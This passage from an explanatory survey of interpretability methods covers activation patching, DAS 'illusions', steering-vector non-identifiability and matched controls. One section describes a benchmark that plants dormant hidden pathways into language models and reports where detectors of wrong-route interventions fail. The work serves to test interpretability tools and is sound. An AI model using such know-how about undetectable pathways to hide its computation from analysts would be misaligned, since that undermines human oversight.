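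This network has 3,072 neurons and multiplies their activations by a matrix to produce the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore don't affect its output, so many directions can be disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much overwriting each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, where 100% means an average difference of zero, and how often the wrong name then had the higher logit. They also repeated each overwrite after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation.

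| Overwritten | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

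In the feed-forward neurons, most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence anything by itself. Overwriting the entire layer even helped the model slightly. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part of the direction reduced its effect only a little. But "ignored" here means only that the three main name mover heads don't read that part, since every direction in this stream can affect at least one later component.

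Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about names. They expect one in almost any feed-forward layer between a component that writes a feature and another that reads it. The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers send forward at that position passes through it, so the original signal can't bypass the overwrite.

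They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A learned direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores. They also connected these directions to a method that edits facts with a small change to one weight matrix. Such an edit can also work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

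### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information over many neurons.

Their main technical objection is that the test also rejects the direction it should accept. The third neuron of the small network is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Part of it, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, has no effect on the output, because twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. Overwriting along the rest, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, changes the output of the "keys" run only from +3 to +2, one fifth of the full change. By this standard, the third neuron is an illusion as well.

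The calculation is right but depends on the choice of scale. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps two fifths of its effect, so the supposed illusion passes more easily than the faithful direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code stretches the remainder back to length one. They expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network it does the opposite, and both directions regain their full effect. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions, because the network has a single output and only one direction in its neurons affects it. This is a good reason to distrust the test in the small network. It is a weaker reason in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs and the ignored part made a large difference in one place and a small one in the other.

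Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network gives no reason to prefer one description to the other, because it computes something like $x - x + x$, and either the first or the last $x$ can count as the copy that reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that a suitable rotation of the axes makes the diagonal the faithful direction and the other two a disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of a feed-forward layer with the residual stream. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a feed-forward layer is a meaningful unit of the model. If it is, a direction inside it that matters only when the layer is in an unnatural state needs explaining, but not if any combination of numbers is an equally good unit.

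The two sides mostly agree about the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position and got almost the same accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They treat 4% as a failure to find anything, since they have seen values around 85% in other work. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads share the signal in GPT-2, so a single component that removes nearly half the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer.

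Wu and colleagues object that each direction for the factual prompts was trained on just one pair of facts. It may have learned only to return the donor's answer, which would be unremarkable and unlikely to carry over to other facts. The objection doesn't apply to name position, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates. The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore less clean than the evidence from the small network, because the name-position direction works on new sentences but rarely flips the answer, and the factual directions that do flip it were each trained on a single pair.

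Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, take a different approach to the dispute. A dormant direction by definition does not vary on ordinary inputs, so an overwrite that makes it vary produces an off-distribution state, whether or not one calls the result an illusion. They then ask when this undermines the conclusion a researcher wants to draw.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

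Some departures make no difference to later computation. If a matrix $W$ processes the state and $Wd = 0$ for some change $d$, then

$$W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh$$

The new state may be one the model never reaches, but the output of the matrix is the same. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from one matrix to any stretch of later layers. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of one number, which is usually 1 in short sentences and 4 in long ones. Setting it to 1 for a long sentence creates an unfamiliar combination, but the sign is still positive, so the later layers' output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless.

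Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which states have four numbers and belong to class A or class B. Three units read the state, and the network answers A if their combined output is above zero:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

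The natural A states are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which activates $u_2$. The natural B states, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, activate nothing. No natural state activates $u_3$.

The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now gives the intended answer, A, but only because $u_3$ outputs 0.5, while the units that detect natural A states are inactive. The fourth number, which is 0 or 1 in natural states, is now $-0.5$. Setting it back to 0 makes the state the exact average of the two natural A states, but the network then no longer answers A.

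Activating $u_3$ can also change the network's answer in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, C, wins if a number supplied by the context is high enough. For natural A and B states, the number must exceed 1.25. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough, because the output of $u_3$ also counts towards C. A researcher who tests only contexts with low values would see the expected answer every time and miss the change. Grant and colleagues note that ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context, which is not feasible.

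Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If someone claims only that adding this vector makes the network answer A in the tested contexts, the route is irrelevant. If the claim is that the network normally uses the feature this vector represents to recognise A, the silent units refute it for the first B state. A change that doesn't affect the later layers' final output can still matter for a claim about one of those layers, since it may have two effects inside them that cancel before the output. Researchers sometimes want such a change, for example to check that a direction has no effect on that output. So no single list of harmless departures suits every claim. Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence that does affect the later layers' output could be pernicious, and they propose a training loss that keeps altered states closer to natural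 ones.

### When the alignment can be anything

DAS can produce misleading directions even though it allows only a linear change of axes. This restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode features as directions. Causal abstraction itself does not require linearity, so the map between the model's states and the algorithm's variables could be more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

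An intervention can produce the right answer by the wrong route if the map between the model's states and the researcher's variables works like a lookup table. As long as the model's states differ from one text to another, the table can relabel them so that one label stands for any variable the researcher chooses. When the researcher swaps that label, the table can translate the result into whichever state makes the model give the predicted answer. The accuracy would be perfect, but it would come from the table rather than from the model's own computation.

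Linear DAS is still not trivial given this result, since a rotation has far less freedom than a lookup table. But how informative high interchange intervention accuracy is depends on how tightly the map is constrained. Researchers who relax the constraints to capture features that aren't directions have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, which Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. Choosing a linear map avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how the model encodes information.

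### Many steering vectors, one behaviour

Steering raises a related problem. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ makes a model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this behaviour cannot identify $v$ as the model's direction for politeness, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the scores change approximately linearly:

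$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the state on each word's score. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and the sum steers the model exactly as $v$ does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for this approximation, that the texts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. Their argument also needs some direction to have exactly zero effect under $J$, which those assumptions don't guarantee. A model has far more words in its vocabulary than entries in a state, so every direction could in principle have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that many directions have little effect, but this doesn't show that any have none. $J$ also differs from text to text, and a single $v_0$ would need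 to have zero effect on all of them. Makelov and colleagues failed to find a direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that has no effect on any later component, which gives some reason to doubt that such a $v_0$ exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and had classifiers score the trait in the resulting text. The scores barely changed, with average differences of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the study's threshold of 0.2. Two ways of extracting a vector also gave similar scores, even when the vectors pointed in quite different directions. In a further test that included other kinds of text, the differences on the original kind of prompt reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which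 Venkatesh and Kurapath attributed to noisy classifiers.

The results for the models' word scores differ from those for the classifiers. Adding a vector at right angles to the steering vector, and of the same length, shifted the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were 27% to 53% smaller than those from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so it is about 1.41 times as large a change. From that difference in size alone, we would expect adding a vector to produce shifts about 29% smaller, and in Qwen they were 27% to 33% smaller.

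Their estimate that 86% to 94% of the dimensions are inert is also weak because it is based on how much the models' states vary along each direction, not on how the later layers respond. If states never vary along a direction, the later layers may ignore it, but it may also be dormant, in which case adding a vector along it could change the output a great deal. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that quite different vectors can produce the same politeness score, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them, if any, the model uses to represent politeness.

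## Can wrong-route successes be detected?

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful overwrites went through a hidden pathway, so there is nothing to check a proposed detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to existing models so that they could switch the pathways off and see which overwrites had depended on them.

### Planting a pathway

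One of their two tasks is choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". The other is choosing between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". They used four models: GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted unit is an artificial neuron that reads the input $x$ of a later feed-forward layer at the last position:

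$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Here $u$ is a direction of length one and $b$ is a threshold. Liu and Chen compute $u \cdot x$ for every prompt in the benchmark and set $b$ 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on every benchmark prompt and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an intervention pushes the later state past the threshold, the unit becomes active. In most cases, each standard deviation of overshoot moves the logit difference by about 3. Liu and Chen plant 24 units at a time. Some push towards the answer that their input direction already correlates with, so an intervention that overshoots can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

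The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream. Half of their units write in the direction that separates the two answers, and the other half in the direction of a random token.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
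- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one, so that no neuron leaves the range it covers on benchmark prompts. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three families are visible, because they push single units outside their natural range.

To label an intervention, Liu and Chen run it again with the planted pathways off. If an overwrite gives a logit difference of −2 with the pathways on and +1 with them off, the answer flips, and they call it a wrong-mechanism success. If the difference shrinks from −2 to −0.5, the answer stays the same, but the pathways supplied more than half of the margin, so the intervention is pathway-dominated. The labels are exact for the planted pathways but don't cover any hidden pathways the model already had, since those stay on in both runs.

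The benchmark covers 928 configurations (combinations of model, task, location, pathway family and random seed) and 1,405,500 interventions. About 79,000 of the interventions come from side runs, some on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The interventions include full overwrites, differences between average states at up to five times their normal strength, and directions from distributed alignment search (DAS).

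### Distance from natural states

An obvious way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. The nearest-neighbour score does this with the distance to the closest natural state. The local-PCA score uses the distance to a flat surface fitted through a group of neighbouring natural states.

Liu and Chen compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the gender task, both distances had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and families, which is worse than guessing. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

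Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Reversing the score would not give a dependable detector either, because its AUROC would be 0.79 for one family in Qwen2.5-7B but near 0.5 for agreement in Pythia-1.4B. Distance does better when failed interventions are included, with both scores having an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for finding pathway-dominated interventions. But this doesn't help a researcher interpreting a success, who has already set the failures aside.

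Part of this result may come from the benchmark's design. The thresholds are just above the highest natural value, so a small overshoot is enough to activate a unit. If the thresholds were much higher, only larger departures would activate the pathways, and distance might work better.

Distance detectors can also flag harmless divergence, which later layers ignore. When Liu and Chen set each detector to find 90% of the harmful cases in a small artificial network, it also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues flagged only 4% of the harmless cases. It takes the part of the altered state that lies off the natural surface, adds it to states from other texts, and checks whether the output changes. In the language models, however, the test's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

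Distance can still matter for other claims, such as whether steering recreates the state a model naturally uses for a task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. In a Qwen model, their steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% of the study's reference effect. In a Llama model, they were 26 times as long and produced 82%. Vectors of natural size had very little effect. This is good evidence that the steering did not recreate the natural state, but it doesn't show which route the answer took.

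*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses distance in another sense, to mean how far the replacement activation is from the original. It proves that a component's indirect effect includes interactions with the states of other components, and that these interactions grow with this distance. Two natural states can be far apart, so this is a reason to worry about large overwrites even when both states are natural.

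### Measuring what the answer depends on

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) looks at the layers after the intervention instead of at the altered state. First, Liu and Chen run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron at the last position, separately for each answer. They leave out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end. Next, they apply the intervention and note which answer wins. They then repeat the run and clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. They do this layer by layer, so each layer works from the clamped results of the one before. Finally, they measure how much of the decision margin is gone:

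$$HPC = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}_x |D(x)|}$$

$D$ is the logit difference after the intervention, $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is that difference with clamping, and the denominator is the median margin on natural prompts, which is 2.5 in the invented example with margins of 3 and 2. If the overwrite moves the logit difference to −1 and clamping moves it back to +2, the lost margin is 3 and HPC is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. If clamping changes nothing, HPC is 0. It is also 0 for a harmless change that leaves the activity of later neurons as it was.

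The next table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC among successful interventions, over the four models and the pathway families in each group. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average natural state, scaled by how much natural states vary in each direction.

| Detector | Visible, gender | Visible, agreement | In-range, gender | In-range, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
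| Local PCA | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

For visible pathways, HPC ranges from 0.82 to 1.00. When Liu and Chen measured only how unusual the later activity was, without clamping it, the range was 0.57 to 0.94. Much of the improvement therefore comes from testing whether the answer depends on the unusual activity.

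The high figures are less impressive than they look, because a silent unit's natural range is zero. Clamping the unit to that range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check. The figures are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, HPC fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 for visible pathways in GPT-2 on the gender task. Results for single configurations are not very stable either. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

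Clamping can also hide a wrong route. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the diagonal overwrite produced the state (0.5, −2.5, 3). The logit difference was −2, entirely because of the second neuron. In natural runs that end in "is", the second neuron is 0 and the third is −2. Clamping both to these values gives 2 × 0 − 2 = −2, so the answer doesn't change and HPC is 0. The clamp removes the hidden signal from the second neuron, but it also moves the third from 3 to −2, which supports the wrong answer. In a real model, a neuron's ranges for the two answers may overlap a lot, which would make this less of a problem.

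A stricter version of HPC clamps only neurons that are almost never active in natural runs with the same answer. In the small network, it would set the second neuron to 0 and leave the third at 3. The logit difference would return to +3, and HPC would be 5 / 2.5 = 2. But in the benchmark the strict version scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, since these act through neurons that are often active in natural runs too.

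### When every unit stays in range

In-range pathways are the hardest test. HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on them in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 for agreement but only 0.54 for gender.

Grant and colleagues' disc example helps explain the failure. The mixture of two singular states lies outside the disc of natural states, but each of its two numbers is within the range that natural states cover, so clamping each number separately to that range doesn't change the mixture.

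Liu and Chen therefore tried a version that accounts for combinations. Before clamping, it moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations that led to the same answer. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models, and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the AUROC stayed close to chance in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). The Qwen figure is based on only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

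### What trained interventions find

DAS training searches for whatever direction gives the right answer, so when it finds a hidden pathway, it does not do so by chance. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes in all four models were pathway-dominated when the pathways were visible.

The results for agreement were more mixed. In GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for this task, visible pathways dominated at most 7% of successes. The share was 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In-range pathways dominated fewer gender successes, between 6% and 25%, perhaps partly because clipping limits how much each neuron can contribute.

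A direction trained on a clean model can still succeed by the wrong route. Liu and Chen also applied directions that DAS had found in the unmodified models to models with visible pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength. Between 31% and 77% of the gender successes were pathway-dominated. A direction that reflects the model's own computation at one strength can therefore activate something else at another.

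They then blocked the genuine route as far as they could by barring DAS from the 32 directions along which the states vary most and from the direction it had found in the clean model. With visible pathways, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and the pathways dominated 76% to 100% of those successes. For agreement in the Pythia models, the pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of the successes, probably because some of the genuine signal lies outside the excluded directions. High interchange intervention accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction belongs to the model's natural mechanism.

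### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to models without planted pathways. They measured the share of successes with an HPC above 1, which means that clamping removes more than a typical natural margin. This share never exceeded 0.8% for full overwrites, differences of averages or ordinary DAS.

Restricted DAS gave a similar result in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the direction of greatest variation and the clean DAS direction were excluded. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that models spread information over many directions, so excluding a few leaves plenty of genuine signal.

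Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes for agreement and 10 of 71 for gender had an HPC above 1, all at the last position after layer 20. They depended on normally active neurons that had left their natural range, rather than on dormant ones. Their states were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural ones than those of full overwrites at the same place, so distance and HPC were consistent here. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because there is no label to check them against. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on the clamped activity, for example if later layers respond to the change.

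The check found almost no other candidates, but a positive control shows that it detects some kinds of pathway far better than others. In models with planted pathways, HPC was above 1 for 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but for at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The check would therefore have missed almost any natural in-range pathway. It would also miss a pathway that changes the answer by contributing less than a typical margin. Because it covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, it could overlook a pathway that runs through attention or other positions.

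Hidden pathways that arise in training may not resemble the planted ones. Liu and Chen chose the thresholds, the strength and the layer, and their units serve no function on any benchmark prompt. A trained pathway might have a function on some other kind of text and become active only when the input is very different from these prompts. The benchmark can show what a detector finds when a pathway of a given kind exists, but not how common such pathways are.

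### Flagging altered states or keeping them natural

Some software already includes a distance-based check. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which give a response a single score that developers use to train chat models. The library fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags an overwritten activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the overwrite has less than 10% of the effect needed to cancel the model's preference between two responses, and pernicious otherwise.

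This rule can't distinguish right-route successes from wrong-route ones, because both have large effects. It would also pass any wrong-route success that stays close to natural states, and such successes were common in Liu and Chen's benchmark. The threshold of 2 is also too low. Under a normal distribution with $d$ dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is $d$. One of the reward models Nadaf studied has 4,096 numbers per state, so an ordinary activation would lie at a distance of about 64, and the rule would flag practically everything. Nadaf reports no test of the check and calls it a partial mitigation. Liu and Chen did not test this exact rule or any reward model, but their results undermine the rule's premise that distance is a good first filter.

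The Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss, which Grant and colleagues adapted to DAS, is a remedy for the training stage. For each overwrite, they average natural states that have the values the altered state is supposed to have. They then penalise the altered state $\hat h$ for differing from this average, $h_{CL}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

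They add this to the usual DAS objective with an adjustable weight. The three-neuron network shows what it can do. The natural state for a singular subject is (−2, 0, −2), and each of these overwrites of the "keys" run gives the predicted answer:

| Overwritten direction | Resulting state | Logit difference | CL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal of the first and second neurons | (0.5, −2.5, 3) | −2 | 19.1 |
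| third neuron | (3, 0, −2) | −2 | 12.6 |
| diagonal of the first and third neurons | (−2, 0, −2) | −2 | −0.5 |

The usual objective doesn't distinguish between them, but the CL loss is highest for the hidden pathway and lowest for the overwrite that recreates the natural singular state.

In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, Grant and colleagues found that a small weight on this loss brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They had to generate extra text because few examples in the original data had the required combination of values. When they trained with only a version of the loss on a small artificial task, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, directions with less divergence also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on.

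Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway. The poor results for nearest-neighbour distance strengthen that warning, but they may not apply to the CL loss. The CL loss pulls a state towards the natural states with the intended values, while the nearest natural state may have the wrong ones. Liu and Chen did not test the CL loss on their benchmark.

They did test a penalty that works further downstream, raising the training loss when later feed-forward activity departs from what is natural for the intended answer. In GPT-2, the only model they tried it on, the penalty cut the share of gender successes dominated by visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Combining the penalty with restricted DAS produced fewer successes, and visible pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of them. The penalty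 can steer training toward the model's own route, but only if the researcher has left that route available.

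## Which controls separate specific content from generic disturbance?

Overwriting the state at "cabinet" lowered the logit difference by 4 in the "keys" run. Liu and Chen's detectors search for the path such a change took through the model. A simpler check is to repeat the intervention without the content under test. If the output changes just as much, that content did not cause the change.

A matched control equals the tested intervention in size, place or format but lacks the content. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, treats only the excess over such a control as evidence:

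$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect on the output, $I_C$ is the intervention that should act through content $C$, and $I_0$ is the control. Suppose a researcher writes the state from "The dogs by the river" into the "keys" run, and the logit difference falls by 1.5. Both subjects are plural, so this fall can't come from a change in grammatical number. Such a change might still explain the remaining 2.5 of the original effect of 4.

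Each control removes a different rival explanation:

| Control | What the researcher writes in | Rival it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-overwrite | the recipient's own state | faulty procedure |
| Random vector | a random change of equal length | size of the change |
| Unrelated real direction | a direction for some other content | any structured change |
| Shuffled donor | a state from another text, at the same layer and position | format and position |
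| Same-answer donor | a state from a text that reaches the same answer another way | wording of the answer |
| Same-computation donor | a state from another text that asks for the recipient's own computation | general context |

### Procedure and size

Overwriting an activation with its own value should leave the model's output unchanged. If the output changes, the code is probably writing to the wrong place or corrupting the values as it copies them.

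A self-overwrite doesn't reveal every fault. It can't reveal misaligned positions, for example, because its donor and recipient have the same length. Eftekharizadeh first compared texts with and without a certain sentence, and misalignment produced an effect of about the expected size, because deleting the sentence had shifted every token after it to an earlier position. Eftekharizadeh fixed this by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of equal length.

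Researchers often use random vectors to control for the size of an intervention. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) draws five, scales each to the length of the steering vector, and subtracts each one's effect from the steering vector's effect on the same pair of texts.

A random vector is a weak control because it may miss every direction the model is sensitive to. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional states. If a single direction determined whether the model wrote "is" or "are", a random vector would typically move the state only about 3.6% as far along it as a tested vector of the same length pointing in that direction. Even if ten directions mattered, the random vector's component within the space they span would be only about $\sqrt{10/768}$,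 or 11%, of its length. A tested vector can therefore have a much larger effect than a random one just because it lies along a sensitive direction, even if that direction has nothing to do with the subject's number.

Real models do seem to be more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector along each direction, and finds that some directions are extremely sensitive. Removing the most sensitive components makes a steering vector more robust but barely changes its length or overall direction. Two vectors of equal length may therefore disturb the model by different amounts.

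A random vector that has no effect at one strength may steer the model at another. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered the model at a fixed strength, but they could steer it effectively when the strength varied with the context.

A large and stable advantage over random vectors does not establish what content a steering vector carries. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the average standardised effect of steering, after subtracting the random controls, was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and zero with the encoding reversed. Both figures hardly varied across the five random draws. The random controls ruled out the size of the intervention as an explanation, but only reversing the encoding showed how much the effect depended on the answer format.

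### Real directions and scrambled labels

A direction that encodes an unrelated feature is a harder test than a random direction, because the model has learned to respond to it. If the intervention targets the subject's grammatical number, this control could be the average difference between past-tense and present-tense states, scaled to the same length as the number direction.

Another control is to scramble the labels before looking for the direction. The researcher keeps the same phrases and procedure but labels a random half of the phrases "singular". The resulting direction still reflects the phrases and the fitting method, but no longer the grammatical distinction.

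*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors matched on how strongly they disturbed the output on unrelated prompts, rather than on length. Across 109 combinations of settings, steering moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction, but, as the paper notes, it doesn't show that the model has only one direction for the behaviour.

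The controls gave conflicting results in Eftekharizadeh's study, which tested whether a model explaining its answer uses what caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations mentioned the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

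Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions to represent which option the cue had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted model accounted for 95% of the variation between states with different cues on held-out questions. Erasing the direction shifted the next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation 0.28% as much as a different cue would. The effect was tiny but statistically clear, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of erasing random directions drawn to match the spread of natural states.

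Directions fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect, so most of the effect required no information about which option the cue had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the random control alone would not have been grounds for rejecting the result. That is true if the real direction only has to have a larger effect than the control. But a stricter rule, fixed in advance, required the control's effect to be reliably below half of the real direction's. The random control failed this rule in two of three repetitions, and the scrambled control failed it in all three.

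The scrambled directions don't isolate the cue's identity perfectly either, because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. But their edits were similar in size to the real direction's (0.83 to 1.04 times as large).

Researchers need to check the size of each edit separately, because erasing two directions of length one can change a state by very different amounts. If a state is (10, 1), erasing the first axis removes 10 and erasing the second removes 1. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the state along a cue direction with the value from the other cue, and the direction met the study's criterion. But this edit changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random control did, so its larger size could explain its larger effect.

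### Does it matter what the donor carried?

When a researcher overwrites whole states, the corresponding control is a shuffled donor, which is a state taken from the same layer and position in another text with the same format. It disturbs the recipient as any foreign state would, but its content does not match the predicted answer.

Eftekharizadeh used a more exact version, in which the model answers a question and then explains the answer in a separate run. Eftekharizadeh copied component states from the first run into the second and measured the change in a score for the explanation. When the first run included the original cue, the score moved by 0.194. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

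When the donor had a cue naming a different wrong option, the score moved by 0.189, so almost all of the effect was common to both donors. In the version with the neutral sentence of equal length, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022. A small cue-specific effect remains possible, but the 0.194 alone is not evidence of one.

A sham donor whose cue named a nonexistent option had ten times the effect of the real donor. Evidently, content that makes no sense in the recipient's context can disturb the recipient more than content that does.

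Even a clear difference between the two donors would have needed careful interpretation. The model always explained the same answer, so changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. A design that crosses donors and recipients in both directions can separate some factors that change together in this way.

### Scoring the target and the distractor separately

The logit difference can rise because the right word's logit rises or because its rival's falls. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) scored the two separately in an experiment modelled on the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour.

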